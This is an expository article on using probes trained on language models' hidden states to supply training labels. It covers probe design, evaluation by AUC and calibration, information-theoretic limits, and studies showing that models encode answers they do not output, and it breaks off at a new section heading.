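# Probes on Hidden States as a Source of Supervision for Language Models

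## What is a probe, and how can it supply training labels?

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a larger neural network, whose weights stay fixed. Researchers have used probes since the mid-2010s to find out what information a network's intermediate computations carry. With a language model, the probe takes vectors that the model computes while producing its output and uses them to predict something, such as whether a text is in French, whether a statement is true, or which option in an exam question is right.

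Those predictions can also help train other models. Training often requires many labelled examples, and experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use one language model to label data for another. The first model's mistakes then end up in the labels. The case for using a probe instead rests on the claim that a model's activations sometimes support a better answer than the one it outputs.

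### From a question to an answer

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions. One very easy test prompt reads, "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Four options follow, from A (yellow) to D (pink), and the prompt ends just before where the answer letter should go.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a second step processes each position separately, and both add their results to the vector already there. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers each, according to *Detecting Errors in Large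 Language Model Responses* (2026).

To choose the next token, the model takes the final hidden state at the last position, rescales it, and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 2 and 2. Ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, and a model that always emits the most likely token will answer A.

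The hidden state can determine a model's multiple-choice answer several layers before the last. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a 32-layer model, Olmo 7B Instruct, on two versions of the same question with the right option in different places, and copied the last-position hidden state from one run into the other. This changed the emitted letter when they copied at layer 24, but not at earlier layers. The logit of the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the hidden state determined the answer a couple of layers before the token scores clearly showed it.

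One can try to decode those earlier layers with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to them directly. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) cautions that the resulting probabilities can be poor, especially in early layers, because training never fitted the intermediate states to that matrix. A probe avoids this problem by learning its own matrix.

### Training a probe

The linear probe owes its standard form to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). For a hidden state h, the probe outputs

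softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights for each possible answer and b has one number for each. With four options and Qwen's 3,584-number states, that makes 14,340 numbers to learn. The formula closely resembles the model's own last step. The differences are that W exists only for this task, with no rows for the thousands of irrelevant tokens, and that h may come from any layer.

Training requires a set of questions with gold labels, which are answers taken as correct. The researcher runs the model once on each question and saves the hidden state. An optimiser then adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the gold label, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.8 on the right answer gives a loss of 0.22, while a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The model's own weights do not change. For a linear probe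 the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Training is also fast once the hidden states are saved. With an image network, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 examples a second through the network itself, compared with 6,000 a second when they trained probes on saved features.

A linear probe can only weigh up the numbers in h and add them. Some researchers therefore put a hidden layer in between. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used

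softmax(W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features. Their h was the last-token state of all 28 Qwen layers joined end to end, 100,352 numbers in total, and their hidden layer had 512 units. The result is a probe with 53 million parameters, which is "small" only beside a model of seven billion. Convexity goes too, and Alain and Bengio thought it premature to use multi-layer probes for that reason. A bigger probe also has more room to learn the task by itself from the gold labels.

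A probe's predictions depend on the labels it was trained on. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used the answers the model went on to give, right or wrong, as training labels. A linear probe on layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, applied before the model had written anything, predicted those answers better than chance. That probe forecasts the model's behaviour, including its errors, so a probe that might correct the model has to be trained on gold labels or some substitute for them.

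### Which layer, which token

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing which layer to probe. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) surveys findings that representations of space and time reach their best quality by about the middle layer, while simpler concepts are available earlier and complex ones only in deeper layers. Some researchers choose a layer in advance by its relative depth. For example, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used layer 10 of a Qwen3 model and layer 9 of a Llama 3.1 model without any search. Others try every layer and keep the best, which overstates the probe's performance if they choose the layer on the same data they use to report results.

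Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, guarded against this. The task was to judge whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, and the data contained 30 logical structures. They trained on 29 structures, chose the layer by cross-validation within those 29, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each structure. For the smallest model, cross-validation selected layer 18 in all 30 rounds.

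The token position also matters. For a multiple-choice question, the obvious choices are the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and the answer letter itself. When the property belongs to a longer passage, no single token is the obvious choice, so a routine approach is to average the states over all tokens. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) does this at layer 12 for 2,000 texts with a property (such as being in French) and 2,000 without, then fits a linear classifier on 80% of the texts and tests it on the rest. Another option is to score each token separately and average the scores, as one variant of the reasoning-trace probes in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* did.

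### Four ways to read one model

A researcher can get a model's answer to a yes-or-no question in several ways. The simplest is to let the model write a response and read it, though the response may contain neither word. With access to the output distribution, the researcher can compare only the probabilities of the tokens YES and NO, or use the answer margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, as a graded score. With access to the activations and some labelled examples, the researcher can train a probe.

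The margin is computed much like the output of a linear probe. Villuri and colleagues point out that the margin equals the final hidden state multiplied by a fixed vector, the unembedding row for YES minus the row for NO. A yes-or-no linear probe also multiplies a hidden state by a vector, but it learns its vector from labels, adds a learned offset, and can use any layer. So when a probe beats the model's answer, the reason could be the vector, the offset or the layer, and each calls for a different remedy.

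The usual measure for comparing the readings is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on where one draws the line between YES and NO. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to diagnostic testing in medicine, describes it as the probability that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three valid conclusions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two invalid ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The valid conclusion scores higher in five of the six possible valid-invalid pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Adding ten to every score would not change the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

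Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions to judge, half of them valid. It answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers were useless as labels. On the same trials, the logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe reached 0.964. Most of the information that seemed hidden was therefore available from the logits, which comparing the probe with the text alone would not have shown.

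AUC measures only ranking. Labels that are probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Its main summary metric, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If 35 of 50 predictions at 0.9 are correct (0.7) and 30 of 50 predictions at 0.6 are correct (0.6), the error is half of 0.2 plus half of zero, or 0.1.

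A language model's confidence can be far from its accuracy. On a set of algebra word problems, Brown and Russell found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average confidence of 74.5% but got 44.7% right. Their probe averaged 52% confidence and got 50.3% right. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a looser test than expected calibration error, since a classifier that is overconfident on half the questions and underconfident on the other half could pass it. Still, a 30-point gap in the model's own output is strong evidence of overconfidence.

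### From predictions to training labels

Confidence matters because a model can train on soft labels, which give a probability for every answer, instead of hard labels, which name only one. Soft labels therefore also indicate which wrong answers are nearly right. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example that a good classifier will seldom mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but will do so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. The paper's method, distillation, trains one network, the student, to match the soft labels of another, the teacher. A confident teacher puts almost all the probability on one answer, so the method divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At temperature 2, the logits 5, 3, 2 and 2 from the corn example give probabilities of roughly 0.55, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12, which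 are spread widely enough for the student to learn from the less likely answers. Where gold labels exist, the student can train on a weighted mix of gold and soft labels.

In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one trained normally made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at temperature 20. The gain is large, though the comparison somewhat favors distillation because the small network had no other protection against overfitting.

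To use a probe in this scheme, researchers train the student to match the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's output distribution, as Brown and Russell did in 2026. A probe label can also act as a reward in reinforcement learning, where each of the model's outputs receives a score and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Both uses differ from the original purpose of probes, which was to analyze networks. Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network to measure it without influencing it. They found that the classes became easier to separate at almost every successive layer. Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that other groups were already training classifiers on word vectors and on the states of translation systems to look for grammar and meaning. By 2021, many papers had used probes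 for analysis, but Belinkov found few cases where a probing experiment had led to a better model. Training on probe predictions came later, and a probe used to reward the model it measures also influences that model.

### Present, used, helpful

People discussing probes often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the hidden states contain the information, meaning that a probe can predict the right answer from the hidden states of questions it was not trained on. An accurate probe is direct evidence for this claim, unless its accuracy comes from something else, such as a clue in the wording.

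A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain some information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy in a related test fell from about 82% to 61%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. These networks were older and smaller than today's language models, but the distinction between containing information and using it applies to both.

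To show that a model uses the information a probe detects, one has to intervene on the model's hidden states, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when they copied them between runs. Such tests have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one test in which adjusting the states along a probe's direction improved a language model's grammar, and another in which erasing properties that probes had detected with high accuracy often did little harm to the model's predictions.

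The third claim, that probe labels improve another model, matters most for training. It can hold even if the second claim is false, because a student receives only the labels and is unaffected by whether the teacher ever acted on the information behind them. The first claim does not guarantee the third, since a student may be too weak to benefit from better labels or may copy the probe's remaining errors. Testing the third claim therefore requires training students and comparing them. Because an ordinary probe is trained on gold labels, a fair comparison has to include a student trained directly on those labels.

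## Can a hidden state contain more information than the output distribution?

The usual argument for probe labels is that a model loses information between its hidden states and its output. Brown and Russell write that a correct answer can be "lost or distorted" in the projection onto the vocabulary. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose *OPRD* method trains students directly on a teacher's hidden states, call the output layer an information bottleneck. In the strict information-theoretic sense, such claims are mostly wrong about the full output distribution, though right about the single answer a model prints. They are easier to defend if "information" means only what a simple predictor can extract.

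### What the data-processing inequality leaves open

Shannon's mutual information, I(Y; Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y, no matter how hard it is to work out how they are related. For a yes-or-no label Y with both values equally likely, it ranges from zero bits, when Z gives no information about the label, to one bit, when Z determines it.

A language model computes its hidden states H from the input text X, and its output distribution P from H. The data-processing inequality is a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about anything else. For any label Y, therefore,

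I(Y; P) ≤ I(Y; H) ≤ I(Y; X)

The left half of the inequality allows the hidden state H and the output distribution P to contain equal information, so it does not establish that any information is lost between them. The right half shows why containing more information would not be enough to make H the better source. The text of the question contains at least as much information as any hidden state, but we still need a language model to answer it.

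### Solving for the hidden state

Whether the output distribution loses anything depends on the unembedding. Let z be the final hidden state at the last position, after normalisation, and let w_i be the unembedding's row for token i. The logit of token i is w_i · z, and softmax turns it into a probability p_i with

log p_i = w_i · z − c

where c is the same for every token. Averaging this equation over the whole vocabulary and subtracting the average removes c:

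log p_i − mean(log p) = (w_i − w̄) · z

Here w̄ is the average row. Everything on the left comes from the output distribution, and z is the only unknown on the right, so each token gives one linear equation. In Qwen2.5-7B, z has 3,584 unknown entries and the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so there are about 42 equations for every unknown.

These equations have exactly one solution if the mean-centred matrix, with rows w_i − w̄, has full column rank. Otherwise, some nonzero direction v has the same product w_i · v with every token's row. Moving z along v then changes all the logits equally, and softmax cancels the change. Only the part of z along such directions cannot be recovered from the full set of probabilities. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) makes the same point geometrically, noting that softmax gives two sets of logits the same probabilities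 only if they differ by a constant.

Real unembeddings seem to pass this test or come close. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) estimated the width of models' hidden states from their outputs alone. It collected logits for many random prompts and counted the independent directions they spanned, ignoring those too small to distinguish from rounding error. This count cannot exceed the rank of the unembedding, so a count equal to the model's width implies full column rank. For five of six open models, the count was within one of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, with 757 directions out of 768, which the paper attributes to the model's own effective dimension. Centring the unembedding can reduce its rank by at most one more.

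The recovery also works in practice. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used it to compress a model's probabilities to roughly the size of its hidden state. For a hidden state of width d, the probabilities of d + 1 tokens are enough in principle, but the paper used d + 100 random tokens because some tokens' rows in the output matrix are almost linearly dependent. A network trained to guess the prompt from the compressed probabilities did about as well as an earlier one that used the entire distribution.

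Yang and colleagues' theorem supports a weaker claim than their statement that the output layer destroys nearly all of what the teacher has computed. The theorem assumes that the unembedding has no zero singular values, so at most one direction in the last layer can be fully hidden from the output. It also describes how sensitive the output is to the other directions. The singular values measure how strongly the unembedding amplifies different directions. If the largest is 100 times the smallest, the same difference in output can correspond to a squared difference in hidden states about 10,000 times larger along the weakest direction than along the strongest. Training a student to match outputs therefore puts almost no pressure on it to match the teacher along weak directions. This limits the training signal, but the output still carries a faint trace of the information in those directions.

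*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) identified the 128 directions in a middle layer of Mistral-7B along which small changes to the hidden state most affected the model's loss. Deleting the state's components along all 128 changed the next-token distribution by only 0.06 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. On several recent models, keeping only the corresponding directions changed the distribution by 5 to 10 nats. So the output can stay almost the same when the hidden state changes, even along the directions where small changes affect the loss most. Bell estimated the directions from 200 examples, too few to identify the exact set of 128 reliably.

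### Recovering the prompt

The equations recover the last layer's state, but many probes read earlier layers, which could contain information that the last layer has dropped. Single steps of a transformer can discard information. Normalisation, for instance, removes nearly all information about a vector's length. But a step that loses information for arbitrary vectors does not necessarily lose it for the vectors that actual prompts produce.

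*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer (the standard design for language models) gives every prompt its own last-token state. A function like this, which always gives different outputs for different inputs, is called injective. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, a limit on prompt length, random initial weights and finitely many steps of gradient descent.

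The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts, using an attention head that copies the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same state. Training preserves this, because gradient steps do not map a region with volume to a set without any. Since the number of possible prompts is finite, all prompts have distinct states with probability one.

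One can still build a counterexample by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for counterexamples that occur by accident. They ran 100,000 prompts through six models and compared every pair of states, about five billion per model, without finding two that were identical. Two states counted as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

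*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches how to extend the proof to outputs. The same argument works if there are weights for which two prompts give different next-token distributions, and one can get such weights by choosing suitable unembedding rows. For a typical model in exact arithmetic, the full distribution for a single next token therefore identifies the whole prompt, which determines every hidden state. This makes all three quantities in the data-processing inequality equal, so a hidden state contains no more Shannon information than the output distribution.

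This weakens one of Brown and Russell's arguments. Their probe was more accurate than the teacher's own answers on algebra problems. Because the probe isn't given the original question, they reason that the correct answer must be recoverable from the hidden states. But a hidden state that identifies the question contains the question in another form. A powerful enough predictor could decode the question and solve it from scratch, so the fact that the answer can be recovered is little evidence of what the teacher had worked out. Their probe was far less powerful than that, and how much a probe can compute by itself is partly an empirical question.

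The theorem also does not account for the finite precision of computers. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the final states of a long sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated get ever closer as the length grows. Eventually rounding makes them equal. The paper links this to failures of Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

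von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models on large samples of prompts, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs to separate also moved closer together as prompts got longer, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed. So injectivity is a good description of ordinary prompts at ordinary precision, with exceptions for long repetitive inputs and very coarse rounding.

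### How an answer loses information

Developers rarely use all 152,000 probabilities when they label data. They keep the probabilities of a few answer tokens, take the most likely token, or let the model write a response. Each of these choices discards information, sometimes all of it.

With four answer letters, the relative probabilities depend on three differences between logits, and thus on three projections of a hidden state with 3,584 dimensions. With YES and NO only one projection remains, the answer margin:

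m = (w_YES − w_NO) · z = u · z

If the model must choose between these two tokens, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which exceeds one half exactly when m is positive. The forced answer therefore depends only on the sign of a single projection of z, as Villuri and colleagues state. Moving z in any of the 3,583 independent directions perpendicular to u changes neither the margin nor the answer.

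A single real number with unlimited digits could still distinguish any finite set of prompts, but computers store numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows 23 billion two-token prompts, so many prompts must share a margin. The margin may still be enough to predict a particular label, since prompts that share a margin may also share the right answer. Taking the sign discards more information, leaving at most one bit, or none if the model always outputs YES.

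Sampling loses information in a different way, by adding randomness. Suppose that half of all conclusions are valid, and that a model gives YES a probability of 0.7 for every valid conclusion and 0.6 for every invalid one. Someone who sees the probabilities can tell the two groups apart perfectly, so the distribution contains one bit of information about validity. The most likely answer is YES in both groups, so it contains zero bits. One sampled answer contains about 0.008 bits. More samples help, but even with 100 per question, someone who sees only the samples would misjudge about one conclusion in seven.

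Villuri and colleagues describe the steps from hidden state to margin to answer as successive garblings, the statistical term for transformations that cannot make evidence more useful. A result by the statistician David Blackwell implies that the best possible prediction of the label cannot improve from one step to the next. A long written response is different because the model computes again for every token it writes, and in doing so may work out an answer that was hard to extract from the first hidden state.

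### Usable information

Shannon's measure gives the same value to a solved problem and an unsolved one, provided that the second determines the solution. For choosing a source of labels, that is not much help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who does the predicting. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to the label y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

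H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of average(−log f[x](y))

(The exact definition uses an infimum, in case no single predictor reaches the lowest value.) Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting without any input, written ∅:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues require that every family V include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

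The loss in this definition is the same cross-entropy that probe training minimises, so the quantity is easy to estimate for probes. For a balanced yes-or-no label, the best prediction without input is 0.5 for each answer, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats. If a linear probe reduces the average loss on new examples to 0.223 nats, it has extracted 0.47 nats, or about 0.68 of the one bit available. Another linear probe might do better, so this is a lower estimate for the family of linear probes. A richer family can only increase the true value, but it needs more data for a reliable estimate.

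Unlike Shannon information, usable information can grow through processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, the encrypted text and its public key reveal everything in the original, so the encrypted text is as informative as the original in Shannon's sense. But it is almost useless to any practical text classifier until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way may have a lot of total information but little usable information.

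A small example shows how a layer could help a linear probe. Let a hidden state contain two numbers, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1 with all four combinations equally likely, and let the label be whether they are equal. A linear boundary can put three of the four combinations on the correct side. But usable information depends on the average loss, and no linear probe can do better than answering 0.5 every time, because the added loss on the fourth combination outweighs any reduction on the other three. The linearly usable information is therefore zero. Now suppose the next layer computes the product ab, which is 1 when the numbers are equal and −1 when they differ. A linear probe can then get every case right, so the linearly usable information rises to one bit, while the Shannon information is one bit in both layers.

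Something similar seems to happen in the small model that Villuri and colleagues tested on logical conclusions. Probes ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.60 up to layer 4, but about 0.95 by layer 16. If every layer identifies the prompt, the total information about validity stayed the same while the part that a linear probe could use grew, presumably because the layers in between did some of the logical work.

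Reconstructing prompts from outputs shows a similar gap between the information present and what a given method can extract. In theory, one full next-token distribution identifies the prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained a network to recover prompts to Llama 2 Chat, and it recovered 24% of held-out prompts exactly from one distribution. Another version recovered 51% from the distributions for 64 successive tokens. The task can be much easier with hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average, by trying candidate tokens until the model reproduced the observed state. But their algorithm needs the states at every position. The last state alone should suffice in principle, but they give no efficient method for using it.

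So whether hidden states contain more information than outputs depends on the kind of predictor and where it reads from. By the equations above, the centred log probabilities are a linear function of z, and if the centred unembedding has full column rank, z is also a linear function of them. In that case, a linear predictor given the full list of log probabilities can compute any score that a linear probe can compute from the last normalised state. The two have the same usable information in principle, but the predictor that uses log probabilities may be harder to train in practice, because directions with weak effects on the output require large weights, which most training methods penalise.

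A linear probe can therefore gain an advantage in two main ways. An earlier layer may hold the answer in a form that is easier to use than its form in the final layer. Or the probe may be compared with only a small part of the output, such as two answer tokens, which discards most of the final state.

### A two-dimensional example

A model with two-dimensional hidden states and a three-token vocabulary can illustrate the second possibility. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 0) for YES, (0, 0) for NO and (0, 1) for the unrelated word "the". A state (z₁, z₂) then gives the logits z₁, 0 and z₂, so the answer margin (YES minus NO) is z₁. The model has to judge six conclusions, three of which are valid.

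| Conclusion | Margin (z₁) | z₂ | Model's answer | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 6 | 1 | YES | valid |
| Valid | 5 | 1 | YES | valid |
| Valid | 3 | 1 | YES | valid |
| Invalid | 4 | −1 | YES | invalid |
| Invalid | 2 | −1 | YES | invalid |
| Invalid | 1 | −1 | YES | invalid |

The probe uses z₂ and classifies every conclusion correctly. The model answers YES every time because YES has the largest logit, so it is right half the time. Its margin separates valid from invalid conclusions much better than its answers do. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, which gives an AUC of 0.89. In the remaining pair, the valid conclusion has a margin of 3 and the invalid one has a margin of 4.

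Moving the threshold for YES from 0 to 2.5 makes the model right in five of the six cases without a probe. The always-YES model that Villuri and colleagues tested was similar, with margins centred 4.6 standard deviations above zero. No threshold can fix the sixth case, because the margin does not depend on z₂.

The full output distribution shows whether a conclusion is valid. The logit of "the" minus the logit of NO is z₂, so "the" is more likely than NO for every valid conclusion and less likely for every invalid one. For the valid conclusion at 3, the probabilities of YES, NO and "the" are about 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11. For the invalid one at 4, they are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. There is no obvious reason to look for validity in the probability of "the", and discovering the connection takes labelled examples, just as training a probe does.

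Even the margin contains the verdict in Shannon's sense, because all six margins differ. An unrestricted predictor could memorise that 3 means valid, 4 means invalid, and so on, and score perfectly. But it would have no basis for classifying a seventh conclusion with a margin of 3.5.

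## What evidence shows that models encode answers they do not give?

Researchers first claimed in 2022 and 2023 that a language model's hidden states separate true from false better than its outputs do. One early method, contrast-consistent search, trained a probe without labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". On topics left out of its training, their probe was right 71% of the time with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, while prompting OPT with a few labelled examples gave 54%. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models write themselves. They asked Mistral 7B 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. It answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. A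 probe trained to detect errors gave its highest score to Blaenavon. Orgad and colleagues concluded that a model can encode the right answer while consistently generating a wrong one.

These results do not settle the question. OPT-6.7B was poor at answering questions about truth, so 54% was easy to beat. Of 245 OPT-written sentences that Azaria and Mitchell collected, GPT-4 judged 84% correctly when simply asked, while the best probe on OPT judged about 71% correctly. A probe that judges one answer at a time may also detect how hard the question is rather than whether the answer is right. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, on mathematical questions, probes on a different model's hidden states predicted a model's correctness just as well as probes on its own. A more demanding test would compare several answers to the same question.

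### Ranking answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built such a test. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method S, which is any rule that uses the model to assign a number to a question q and a candidate answer a. One pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and computes

K = (pairs where S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (all pairs)

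A tie between a correct and an incorrect answer counts as a failure. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which Gekhman and colleagues treat as full knowledge. The complete definition also averages over paraphrases of the question, but they used one wording per question to save computation.

K is close to an AUC computed separately for each question, so a scoring method does not earn a higher K by telling easy questions from hard ones. A misplaced threshold, like the one Villuri and colleagues found, also cannot create a gap in K.

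By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its hidden states has a higher average K than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can try every score based on output probabilities, and a score that used the complete output distribution could usually match any linear probe on the last layer. In practice, Gekhman and colleagues compared a probe with three common ways of scoring an answer from the output.

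The first score, P(a|q), is the probability that the model generates the answer when asked the question. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities, which penalises long answers, so the second score takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens. An answer with token probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.1 on the first and about 0.32 on the second. The third score, P(True), comes from a separate prompt that shows the model the question and a proposed answer, and asks it to reply A for correct or B for incorrect. P(True) is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and B.

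The facts came from Wikidata and covered people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. They tested about 1,700 questions on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question, they generated one answer by picking the most likely token at each step and sampled 1,000 more. For the 64% of questions where the model never produced the dataset's answer, they added it to the candidates. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded all the candidates and was more than 99% accurate in a manual check of 1,080 grades.

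The probe was a linear classifier on the hidden state the model computes after reading a question and a candidate answer. It learned from 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. For each question, the training data included the model's correct answer and one incorrect answer sampled at a high temperature. Including questions the model could not answer might have taught the probe to recognise whether the model knew the topic rather than whether an answer was correct.

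The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training data, training methods or architecture could explain the difference between models, but they did not test this.

P(True) was the best output score in every case, so these models were better at checking a proposed answer than at producing one. P(True) also explains why Llama's gap is small, since the probe beat the other two output scores by much more. The comparison still favours the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations and the output scores had no training.

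### The Volvo B58

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
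| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Answer probability ranks Volvo above every incorrect answer except BMW, and Volvo Buses above none of them, so it ranks only three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) ranks Volvo Buses much higher but ties it with BMW Group, and that pair doesn't count as correct. Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

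However, a perfect K does not make these scores good training labels. The probe gave Volvo 0.080, barely more than the 0.065 it gave BMW Group. All six answers scored below 0.5, the usual cutoff for marking an answer as right, so all six would be labeled wrong. The scores would still work well for choosing the better of two answers.

### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the model was very unlikely to generate the right answers to these questions. Yet when Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions. In 7.2% of questions, the probe did this even though the model had sampled no correct answer in any wording and gave the added answer a probability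 below 1%.

Luck is unlikely to explain this result. The counts from the grading check imply that spouse questions had an average of roughly 200 distinct candidates each, so a random ranking would seldom put the added answer first. The probe's training should also have worked against the result. Its correct examples were the answers the model was most likely to give, and its incorrect examples came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce improbable text. A probe that had only learned to prefer probable answers would have ranked these never-sampled answers near the bottom.

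Some influence of style is harder to rule out. The correct training examples and the answers added by hand both matched the dataset's wording, so the probe could have learned to favour that kind of wording. But style alone is unlikely to explain how the probe picked one person's name out of dozens of others in the same format.

### Choosing an answer by its score

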